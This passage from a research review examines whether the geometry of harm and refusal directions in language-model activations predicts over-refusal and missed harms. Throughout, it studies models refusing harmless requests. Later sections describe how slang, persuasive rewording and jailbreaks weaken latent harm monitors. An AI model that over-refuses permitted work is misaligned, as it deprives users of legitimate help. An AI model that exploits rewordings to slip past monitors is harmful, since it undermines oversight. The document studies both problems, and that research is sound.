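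The shared baseline could explain much of this, though that is an inference the study didn't test. Let m be the average of all the harmful prompts, s the average of the ten Alpaca prompts, and a_k the way one kind of harm differs from m. The difference-in-means direction for that kind is then (m − s) + a_k. If the a_k are perpendicular and m − s is about 4.4 times as long as each of them, every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.95. The common part, m − s, includes harmfulness but also every other difference between the harmful prompts and those ten Alpaca prompts, such as phrasing. Probes aren't differences in means, but training them against the same ten prompts should have a similar effect.

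Some of the probes' behaviour fits this explanation. Their average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out data of the same kind to 65% on other datasets. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the" and "Halifax". One probe gave the word "weapon" a score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening "cooking weapons".

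The clusters may be mostly noise. Subtracting one direction from another cancels the common part, so the clusters depend on the remaining 5% of the variance. Ten prompts per kind may be too few to measure that reliably.

But different kinds of harm probably do share something real inside the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* reports that many kinds of harmful output depend on one compact set of weights, based on experiments that removed weights from models. This finding is about producing harmful text, and models may recognise harmful requests in a different way. Shah and colleagues also found that steering along the common axis raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%, but a direction that mixed harmfulness with phrasing could have the same effect.

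A simple control would replace the 55 harms with 55 harmless subjects, such as gardening and chess, and keep the same ten Alpaca prompts as the baseline. If one axis still accounted for nearly all the variation, the baseline would be the likely cause.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, which they suggest is because each kind of harm has a more complex structure than a single direction. The small drop doesn't by itself show this, because removing a probe's direction doesn't remove the whole difference between the averages. In the two-dimensional example, the self-harm average differs from the ordinary average by (3, 4), and the self-harm probe points along (3, 1). Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of (−0.9, 2.7), from which a new probe could still classify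 77% of prompts correctly, compared with 96% before.

Removing the difference in means itself has a much larger effect. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) removed it from the activations of four small instruction-tuned models and fitted a new direction to what was left. The new direction's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, averaged only 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.78 when the activations came from the last token.

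### High accuracy in an untrained network

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, measured harm directions throughout the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). The study computed difference-in-means directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 checkpoints, from the first step to the finished model, using 1,000 training prompts per kind. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca.

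Near the start of training, before the network could have learned anything about harm, the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. An untrained network gives each word its own random vector. If harmful prompts contain "steal" and "kill" and harmless ones contain "summarise", their average vectors differ, and a direction can separate them even if the network has no concept of harm.

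Pace and colleagues confirmed that wording was part of the cause. When they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. When they compared harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure, the untrained network scored close to chance. Rephrasing the harmless versions raised early scores again, so differences in sentence structure also help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

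Even a difference in punctuation can make two sets of prompts easy to separate. Every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, ends in a full stop, and almost none of the Alpaca prompts do. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation mark alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, and therefore removed it before taking any measurements.

The same problem affects distances between concepts. In the Olmo model, drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime, and violence formed a fairly tight group, while privacy violations stood apart. Some of this pattern appeared in the untrained network, so shared vocabulary or sentence structure probably caused part of it. The distances changed most during the first 100,000 training steps, then became much more stable.

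The persistent differences between the seven kinds of harm also show that a shared Alpaca baseline doesn't always hide the structure, at least with 1,000 prompts per kind instead of ten. But they don't settle what happened in Llama, a different model that Shah and colleagues measured with probes.

An untrained copy of a model is a useful control when forecasting which concepts the trained model will confuse. If distances in the untrained copy predict those errors as well as distances in the trained model do, the learned geometry adds nothing to the forecast beyond what comparing the words would provide.

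### Layers and tokens

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) computed a self-harm direction at every layer of four small models, using social media posts with and without self-harm content. The direction changed gradually but substantially across layers. Average cosines were 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network.

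A self-harm direction from layer 5 therefore can't be compared with a medicines direction from layer 25. The rotation may not affect comparisons within a single layer, because the angle between two concepts stays the same if both rotate together. Pace and colleagues found that the seven harm directions in Olmo changed at about the same times during training, but neither study shows that pairs of concepts keep their angles from layer to layer.

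The choice of layer also depends on the measure. One measure is the distance between the means of two groups of posts, divided by the posts' spread along the line joining those means. In Llama-3.2-3B, on one of the two datasets, this distance between self-harm and control posts was largest at layer 14 of 28, but probe accuracy kept rising until layer 27.

The gap between two models can also depend on which measure is used. On the same dataset, the best probes for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUROC (0.969 and 0.972), but the distance between the averages was 1.18 units of spread in Gemma and 2.08 in Llama. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma's self-harm signal is weak in any one direction but spread over many, so a probe can combine it in a way that a single difference in means can't. Raw distances are even harder to compare, since they ranged from 3.1 in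 one model to 6,767 in another, on different datasets.

The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Llorente-Saguer summarised the same prompts at the same layer in two ways, one taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens and the other using only the last token before the model's reply. The resulting harm directions were 73 degrees apart on average in four small models (a cosine of about 0.3), yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Two unrelated concepts measured with a single method against a shared baseline could easily have a higher cosine than these two directions for the same concept.

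Llorente-Saguer concludes that such a direction can be used to detect harm in one particular summary of the activations, but isn't necessarily the feature the model uses. Activations at the last token before the reply are arguably more relevant for predicting refusals, because the model starts its answer there.

With 32 layers, four measures and two ways of summarising a prompt, a researcher can produce 256 tables of distances, and the best of them may fit a set of known errors well just by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the layer, measure and summary method before seeing the errors, as with the list of categories.

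### When perpendicular directions interact

A cosine of 0 doesn't guarantee that two directions have separate effects. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that control refusal by optimising them for their effect on the model, instead of subtracting averages. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

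r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where the b are perpendicular to each other. Adding a direction from the cone should make the model refuse more, and removing it should make the model refuse less. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though many directions in the larger cones had weaker effects, especially in small models.

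In a five-dimensional cone, b₁ and b₂ have a cosine of 0 with each other, and the direction in the middle has a cosine of only 0.45 with each of the five basis directions. All of them affect refusal. A harmless subject could therefore be perpendicular to one refusal direction and lie exactly along another, which makes over-refusal harder to predict from a single direction. An optimiser found these directions, so it is less clear how often ordinary prompts use all of them.

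Perpendicular directions can also affect each other in later layers. Let x and y be a prompt's scores on two perpendicular directions, and suppose the next layer adds max(0, x + y − 1) to x. A prompt with x = 1 and y = 1 leaves that layer with x = 2. Setting y to 0 before the layer leaves x at 1, half as large, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0. Real layers contain many non-linear steps like this.

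Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other's presence in the activations of later layers. They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence, in which removing either direction must leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing this test, and removing more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

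The same test could be applied to self-harm and medical advice. It takes more computation than a cosine, because the model has to process every prompt again with one direction removed, but it doesn't require knowing which requests the model gets wrong.

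## Does the geometry of refusal forecast over-refusal?

The simplest geometric forecast is that a model will refuse a harmless request whose representation lies close to those of harmful ones, as Shepard's theory of generalization suggests. Experiments give this forecast some support, but its success depends on what the request is close to.

### Scoring requests on the refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from a model's activations prevented the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. Because the direction helps cause refusals, a request's score along it is a natural predictor of whether the model will refuse.

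In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this on roughly 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They computed the refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and then used it to score the posts. Because the posts disclosed distress rather than asking for harmful help, the researchers treated refusing to engage as a safety failure in itself.

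Llama-3.1-8B explicitly refused between 5.5% and 13.6% of the posts, depending on the dataset. A randomly chosen refused post scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one 88% to 93% of the time. For Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the figure was 73% to 90%.

This is close to a held-out forecast, but it only ranks the posts and doesn't predict how many the model will refuse. Even a good ranking leaves many false alarms when refusals are rare. With an AUC of 93%, if the model refuses 6% of posts and the scores for refused and answered posts are normally distributed with the same spread, the top-scoring tenth of posts would contain about 70% of the refused posts. The model would have answered nearly three in five of the posts in that tenth.

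The results were worse for vaguer refusals and for some other models. When Goel and colleagues also counted replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy, Phi-4-mini's figure on the Reddit posts fell from 90% to 74%. By the same count, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 83% on one dataset and 49% on another, with about 20 refusals in each. A predictor based on words such as "suicide" might also do well on these posts, so the scores don't show that the model confuses a disclosure with a harmful request.

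Instructions can also change the scores. When Goel and colleagues included a protocol written with clinicians in the prompt, Phi-4-mini's scores along the refusal direction fell by roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations. A forecaster therefore has to measure the scores under the system prompt the model will use in deployment.

### How refusals spread during training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied why over-refusal appears. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless requests that sounded harmful. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of the harmful requests, and the refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded harmful had passed 20%.

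Each training step on a harmful request changes the model's weights to make a refusal more likely. This also changes the model's output for every other request, by an amount roughly proportional to the similarity of the two requests' gradients. A request's gradient measures how much each weight affects the model's output for that request.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights and a harmful request has the gradient (3, 1). A training step on that request raises its refusal score in proportion to 3×3 + 1×1 = 10. The same step raises the score of a harmless request with gradient (3, 0) in proportion to 9, and that of one with gradient (0, 1) in proportion to 1. The model learns to refuse the first harmless request almost as fast as the harmful one.

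Lu and colleagues measured this similarity using 25 harmful, 25 harmful-sounding and 25 ordinary requests. The similarity between the harmful and harmful-sounding requests was high and changed little during training, so a developer could measure it before safety training begins. But they compared group averages and didn't test whether the similarity of a particular pair predicts a particular error.

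They also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gradient similarity of two requests can't exceed a weighted similarity of their activations by more than a small error. If this holds in practice, training on a harmful request should hardly affect requests with very different activations, but it may or may not affect those with similar activations.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found evidence for a narrower rule, that over-refusal depends on a request's distance from the harmless parts of the training examples. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as an everyday activity or the words "can you help me". Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers, because the model may learn to refuse them along with the harm.

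They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became a question about opening it legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each of these triggers at three levels. The first changed the wording but kept all the content, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several. At the third level, the filing cabinet question became one about safely obtaining documents from an office. The table gives the share of these harmless requests that two models refused before and after safety training.

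| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fell as the requests moved away from the training data, which is what a generalization gradient predicts. New wording made almost no difference after training, which suggests that the models responded to more than exact phrases, though the rewrites often kept the main nouns. This training doesn't explain all of the fall, since Llama 2 already refused the loosest rewrites less often before it, perhaps because they sound more innocent.

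The same pattern appeared in the activations. The ordinary user questions that a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered were to theirs. Developers have the training data, so they could calculate these similarities for any new subject.

But the same distance can lead to very different refusal rates, depending on the harmless examples in training. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmful requests together with either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless requests made from the triggers. With the general instructions, the model refused 99.9% of OR-Bench-Hard and 95.8% of a set of school math problems. With the trigger-based requests, it refused 59.2% of OR-Bench-Hard and 1.0% of the math problems, but it also failed to refuse more harmful requests, 8.0% instead of 1.4% on one test.

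This resembles Shepard and Kannappan's small network, which separated neighbouring tones once it had trained on both sides of a boundary. The mathematics problems are harder to reconcile with the simple hypothesis, since they have little in common with harmful requests. A model that refuses nearly all of these problems has become cautious about almost everything, which distance from harmful requests can't explain.

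### Refused requests inside their own task

Many over-refusals occur when a user asks a model to do a harmless task with an unpleasant text, such as judging the sentiment of a violent sentence. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied such cases in Llama-3.1-8B with five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decoding ciphers and answering questions from a supplied text. They counted any refusal of a legitimate task as an over-refusal, however harmful the text. They did not count rephrasing as legitimate, because rewriting a harmful text persuasively can itself be harmful.

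Maskey and colleagues found that the activations of refused translation requests lay among those of the translation requests the model answered. Over-refused sentiment requests likewise lay among the other sentiment requests. If the model refused these requests because they resembled harmful ones, their activations should lie near those of the harmful requests it refuses.

They measured the clusters with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the prompts in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

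s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is 1 for tight, widely separated clusters and about 0 when clusters overlap. If other clusters are 10 units away on average, a score of 0.45 means that prompts in the same cluster are 5.5 units apart, and a score of 0.17 means that they are 8.3 units apart.

Grouping prompts by task gave a score of 0.45 at layer 12. Grouping the prompts within each task by whether the model refused them gave at most 0.17, in a later layer. The distances therefore reflect the task much more than the refusal.

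As a made-up example of how this affects the simple forecast, suppose the first coordinate of an activation depends on the task and the second on harm, and harmful requests have an average activation of (0, 6).

| Requests | Average activation | Distance from harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ciphers, all answered | (3, 0) | 6.7 |
| Translations, refused | (10, 2) | 10.8 |
| Translations, answered | (10, 0) | 11.7 |

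Cipher requests are represented closest to harm, so distance alone predicts that the model will refuse them most, but it answers all of them. Among translation requests, the refused ones are closer to harm than the answered ones, so distance predicts refusals within a task. This may be why the refusal direction did well in Goel and colleagues' test, where every post came with the same instructions.

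A low silhouette score doesn't rule out such a within-task forecast, because the score uses every dimension. Suppose refused and answered translations differ on average by three standard deviations along one direction and not at all along 99 others with the same spread. The silhouette score would be only about 0.02, but a well-placed boundary would classify 93% correctly.

Maskey and colleagues also compared two difference-in-means directions. Both start from answered harmless requests, but one leads to refused harmful requests and the other to over-refused harmless requests. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17, so they overlap only partly.

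Removing the harmful-refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but over-refusals only from 55% to 25%. A method that treated each task separately eliminated the over-refusals and left refusals of harmful requests at 30%. The better direction for changing over-refusals therefore seems to depend on the task, and the same may be true for predicting them.

The evidence for two separate directions is weaker than the evidence for task clusters. All 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis (20) and translation (28), while the answered requests covered all five tasks, so the over-refusal direction reflects differences in task as well as in refusal. The two directions also share a baseline, which can give even unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.5. On a larger set of 12 tasks, the cosine between the directions was 0.67 in the same model and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B, where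 they nearly coincide. The task clusters were about as strong in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama.

Linear probes didn't settle whether the two kinds of refusal differ inside the model. A probe could tell over-refusals from harmful refusals perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have relied on wording, since the two groups of texts came from different datasets. A probe also identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer, probably because all prompts for a task share a template. The task clusters still interfere with a forecast based on raw distance, even if they reflect only the template.

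Distances within a task also can't predict how refusal rates differ between tasks. On the larger set, the model refused 36.7% of harmless translation requests, 27.7% of sentiment requests and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but under 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle a sentence's words. Each task needs its own threshold, much like a response bias in the similarity-choice model, and a forecaster has to estimate it from known refusals. For a new task, distance could at best predict which texts the model is most likely to refuse.

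### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. A request may be incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, two concerned missing abilities, two concerned unclear requests, and one concerned over-refusal on XSTest.

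In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals of unclear or impossible requests. The true overlap may be smaller than these cosines suggest, because ten of the eleven directions used harmless prompts from the same pool as their baseline.

Joad and colleagues tested whether such different directions cause different errors. They steered three models along each direction and gave them 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. The unsteered model's d' on this set was therefore 0.

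Steering raised refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. Steered Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, regardless of direction. Across all three models and eleven directions, 47.5% to 53.5% of decisions were correct. In signal detection terms, steering moved the criterion and left d' near 0.

Any two directions will seem equivalent once the model refuses nearly everything, so the comparison is less striking than it looks. The cases where steering had a weaker effect are more informative. With the direction for incomplete requests, Llama-3-8B refused 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the harmless ones, and Qwen-7B refused 50% and 47%, so each model still refused the two groups at similar rates. Joad and colleagues also report that the two rates rose together as steering strength increased.

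The directions did affect how the models refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals in which the model stressed that it wasn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features. They found a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, and many specific to one or a few kinds. Removing a safety direction also left many refusals of unclear or impossible requests in place, so the kinds of refusal are related but not identical.

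This suggests making two forecasts for a confusion matrix that has a column for each kind of refusal. A single score for the shared core may predict how often the model refuses, which is the sum of the refusal columns. Distances to the eleven kinds may then predict how the refusals divide among those columns. If so, two harmless subjects could be closest to different kinds of refusal and still have the same refusal rate.

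This is an inference from steering, which adds the same direction to every prompt. Real requests differ from each other in many directions at once, and Joad and colleagues didn't test whether their distances predict which kind of refusal a request gets.

### Paraphrases with opposite outcomes

A forecast based on distance has to make similar predictions for nearly identical requests, but models sometimes refuse one wording of a request and answer another. To study this, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each. They kept paraphrases that a separate language model placed close to the original, that changed enough of its characters and that passed an automatic safety check.

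They ran nine models on the set and computed a Confusion Index for each refused prompt. The index compares the refused prompt r with the five most similar prompts a that the model answered:

CI(r) = ⅕ · Σ_a [ 0.4·drift(a, r) + 0.1·shift(a, r) + 0.5·contrast(a, r) ]

Drift is the average cosine distance between matching tokens of the two prompts. Shift is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Contrast is the difference in how poorly the model predicts each prompt as a whole, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 for all five neighbours, the index is 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.77.

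A model's overall index is the average index of its refused prompts. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
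| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts but had very different Confusion Rates. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the refusal rate does not show how consistently a model refuses. The index varies much less, from 0.670 to 0.754, so the Confusion Rate exaggerates differences between models whose scores lie on either side of the 0.75 cutoff.

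A high index also may not mean that a refusal is inconsistent. All three parts of the formula grow as the refused prompt and its answered neighbours become more different, and a larger difference could justify treating them differently. The neighbours don't have to be paraphrases of the same prompt either. A model that refused most of the set, such as Llama 2 13B, has fewer answered prompts nearby, which alone could raise its index.

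The index can't forecast over-refusal on a new subject because it is calculated from prompts the model has already refused and the neighbouring prompts it answered. Its closest use in forecasting would be to check whether a model's refusals are regular enough to predict.

Under any smooth distance rule, a small change in distance changes the predicted chance of refusal only slightly, so two close paraphrases get nearly the same prediction. When the model refuses one and answers the other, the rule can't assign a high probability to both outcomes.

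Distance from the refusal threshold can predict a subject's average refusal rate perfectly even when paraphrases of the same request often get opposite outcomes. Suppose the scores for different wordings of a request are normally distributed, with an average one standard deviation below the threshold. The model refuses 15.9% of the wordings, and two random wordings get opposite outcomes 27% of the time (2 × 0.159 × 0.841). Such contradictions would count against the forecast if they were common for subjects far from the threshold.

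ParaGuard can't yet separate these cases because Anonto and colleagues selected paraphrases and neighbours by their distance in other language models. Two prompts that are close in those models may be further apart in the activations of the model that refuses one of them.

### The form of the training answers

Over-refusal also depends on how the refusals in the training data are written. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned copies of one base model on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, and changed only the form of the answers to the harmful requests.

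The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct both consist of harmful requests, so lower figures are better for them. The XSTest figure is the share of its safe prompts that the model answered fully.

| Form of the training answers | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% |
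| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Dropping the stock statement raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 71%, with little change in the share of harmful prompts answered. The model got better at telling safe prompts from harmful ones (measured by d'), and didn't just become more willing to answer. Using XSTest as the harmless set, d' rose from 1.8 to 2.6 with AdvBench as the harmful set, or to 2.1 with MaliciousInstruct. In Mistral-7B, one of the other three base models that Kim and Kim trained, the share of safe prompts answered rose from 49% to 75%.

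The opening "Thank you for asking!" was almost as damaging as a refusal statement, although it has nothing to do with safety. Kim and Kim suggest that when every answer to a harmful request opens the same way, the model learns to link that opening to superficial features of the requests, such as a risky word. More varied statements reduced false refusals, as did rationales that name the requested action.

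To test the link to particular words, the researchers added the refusal statement only to training answers for requests that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 requests. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% after training on rationales alone. When the word was one of four others, the model still answered 88% to 90% of the harmless "shoot" questions.

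The effect was less specific for "money". The share of harmless money questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, and to 42% when any other word was chosen. With 50 questions per word, that six-point difference is only three questions.

These results are another reason to measure distances in the finished model. All the versions of Llama in the table started from the same weights and were trained on the same requests, but the share of safe prompts they failed to answer fully ranged from 20% to 61%. Distances in the finished models might reflect this difference. Kim and Kim examined how the models chose their first word and which words in a request influenced them, so it is unknown whether the distances between concepts also changed.

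## Does geometry forecast missed harms and category errors?

A model can miss a harm in two ways. Its activations for a harmful request may resemble those for harmless requests, or they may represent the harm and the model may answer anyway. Only the first is a confusion of concepts, so distances between concepts should predict only that kind of miss.

Two subjects can have the same rate of missed harm for different reasons. Suppose a model fails to register 20% of harmful requests about fraud, and answers all of those plus 5% of the rest. Its rate of missed harm for fraud is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%. If it fails to register 5% of harmful requests about weapons, and answers all of those plus 20% of the rest, the rate for weapons is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 24%. Fraud would lie closer to harmless subjects than weapons would, so a forecast based on distance would wrongly predict more missed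 harm for fraud.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to tell the two kinds of miss apart inside a model. Chat templates place a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the model's reply. Removing these tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, so the paper compares activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

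Zhao and colleagues located two clusters at each position, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
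| Harmless request, refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by how the model was about to respond. This suggests that many missed harms and over-refusals occur even though the model hasn't confused harmful requests with harmless ones.

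Alternatively, the model may change its assessment of the harm between the two positions. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represented.

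The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't. For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely in both cases.

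Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and the harm signal hardly changed. A model that refuses and a model that complies can therefore have nearly the same harm geometry, which makes it hard to forecast compliance from that signal.

### Rewording can weaken the harm signal

Some missed harms do look like cases where the model failed to register the harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated the comparison of the two positions on 15 open models, using Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard. It scores a request by how much closer it lies to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one.

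To find out whether the score follows a model's own decisions, they looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Let π_AB be the chance that model A's score ranks a request A refused above one A answered, and let π_BA be the same for model B. Their statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If the two models' scores agreed on every request, a π_AB of 0.7 would force π_BA to be 0.3, because B answered every request in the set that A refused. Π would be 0. If each model's score followed its own refusals with a π of 0.7, Π would be 0.4. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template, which supports the claim that the two positions carry different information.

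Mishra and colleagues also measured how well the score separates harmful requests the model will refuse from those it will answer, which is close to forecasting missed harms. The table gives the median chance that a refused harmful request scored higher than an answered one.

| Score | Ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Word-based classifier that never sees the model | 62% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 71% |
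| Latent Guard, end of the template | 90% |

The harm signal is only nine points better than a classifier based on words. The refusal signal does much better, but it comes from the activations that produce the first word of the reply. The model's probability of starting with a typical refusal word ranked the requests about as well, at 85% to 95% depending on the model, so a developer who has the prompts could get a similar ranking by running the model for one token.

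Mishra and colleagues then tested requests that other researchers had reworded with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful ones. Latent Guard, using the activations at the end of the request, flagged only 23% when its threshold was set to flag as many harmless requests as each model refused. If the activations had encoded most of the harms, even in requests the models answered, Latent Guard should have flagged more harmful requests than the models refused.

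Zhao and colleagues had reported a much better result for persuasive prompts. In Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. In the newer test, Llama Guard 3 did better than Latent Guard on every model.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) also found a weaker harm signal in harmful requests that a model answered than in those it refused. More indirect wording weakened the signal further.

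The choice of detection tool partly determines whether a model seems to recognize a harm. Persuasive wording reduced Latent Guard's accuracy in all 15 models, but not that of a linear probe trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests. The activations still contained information about the harm, though the model may not have used it.

The labels can also be unreliable. Mishra and colleagues counted a request as answered unless the reply contained a listed refusal phrase. Outside auditors read 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used unlisted phrases. A forecast fitted to such labels would learn mostly to predict replies that give no harmful help.

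### Registered harms that models still answer

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model that works in English and the major Indian languages but refuses less reliably in some languages than in others. In its middle layers, the harm directions for different languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and each Indian language tested. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. Their cosine never exceeded 0.10 for all the languages together, though it reached 0.15 in Tamil.

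These cosines suggest that the model detects harm in much the same way in every language and that the gap between languages arises later. But a cosine ignores length, and the English harm vector was at least 1.5 times as long as any other. A probe was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English. A measure that includes signal strength might therefore have predicted some of the gap.

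Harm detection can still affect refusal despite the near-zero cosine. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of the reply, the model refused most of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but few harmless ones.

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations represented harm in medical requests that it answered. They gave Gemma-3-27B 20 clearly unsafe requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. They used a second model to turn the activations into short descriptions, rather than measuring distances, and a third to check the descriptions for safety concerns or refusals.

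Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and answered six. While Gemma was reading the requests, a safety concern appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 it refused, all six it answered and none of the ordinary questions. The signal therefore separated unsafe requests from ordinary ones but didn't predict which unsafe requests Gemma would answer. Once Gemma began to reply, descriptions of refusal appeared for all 14 refused requests and none of the six it answered.

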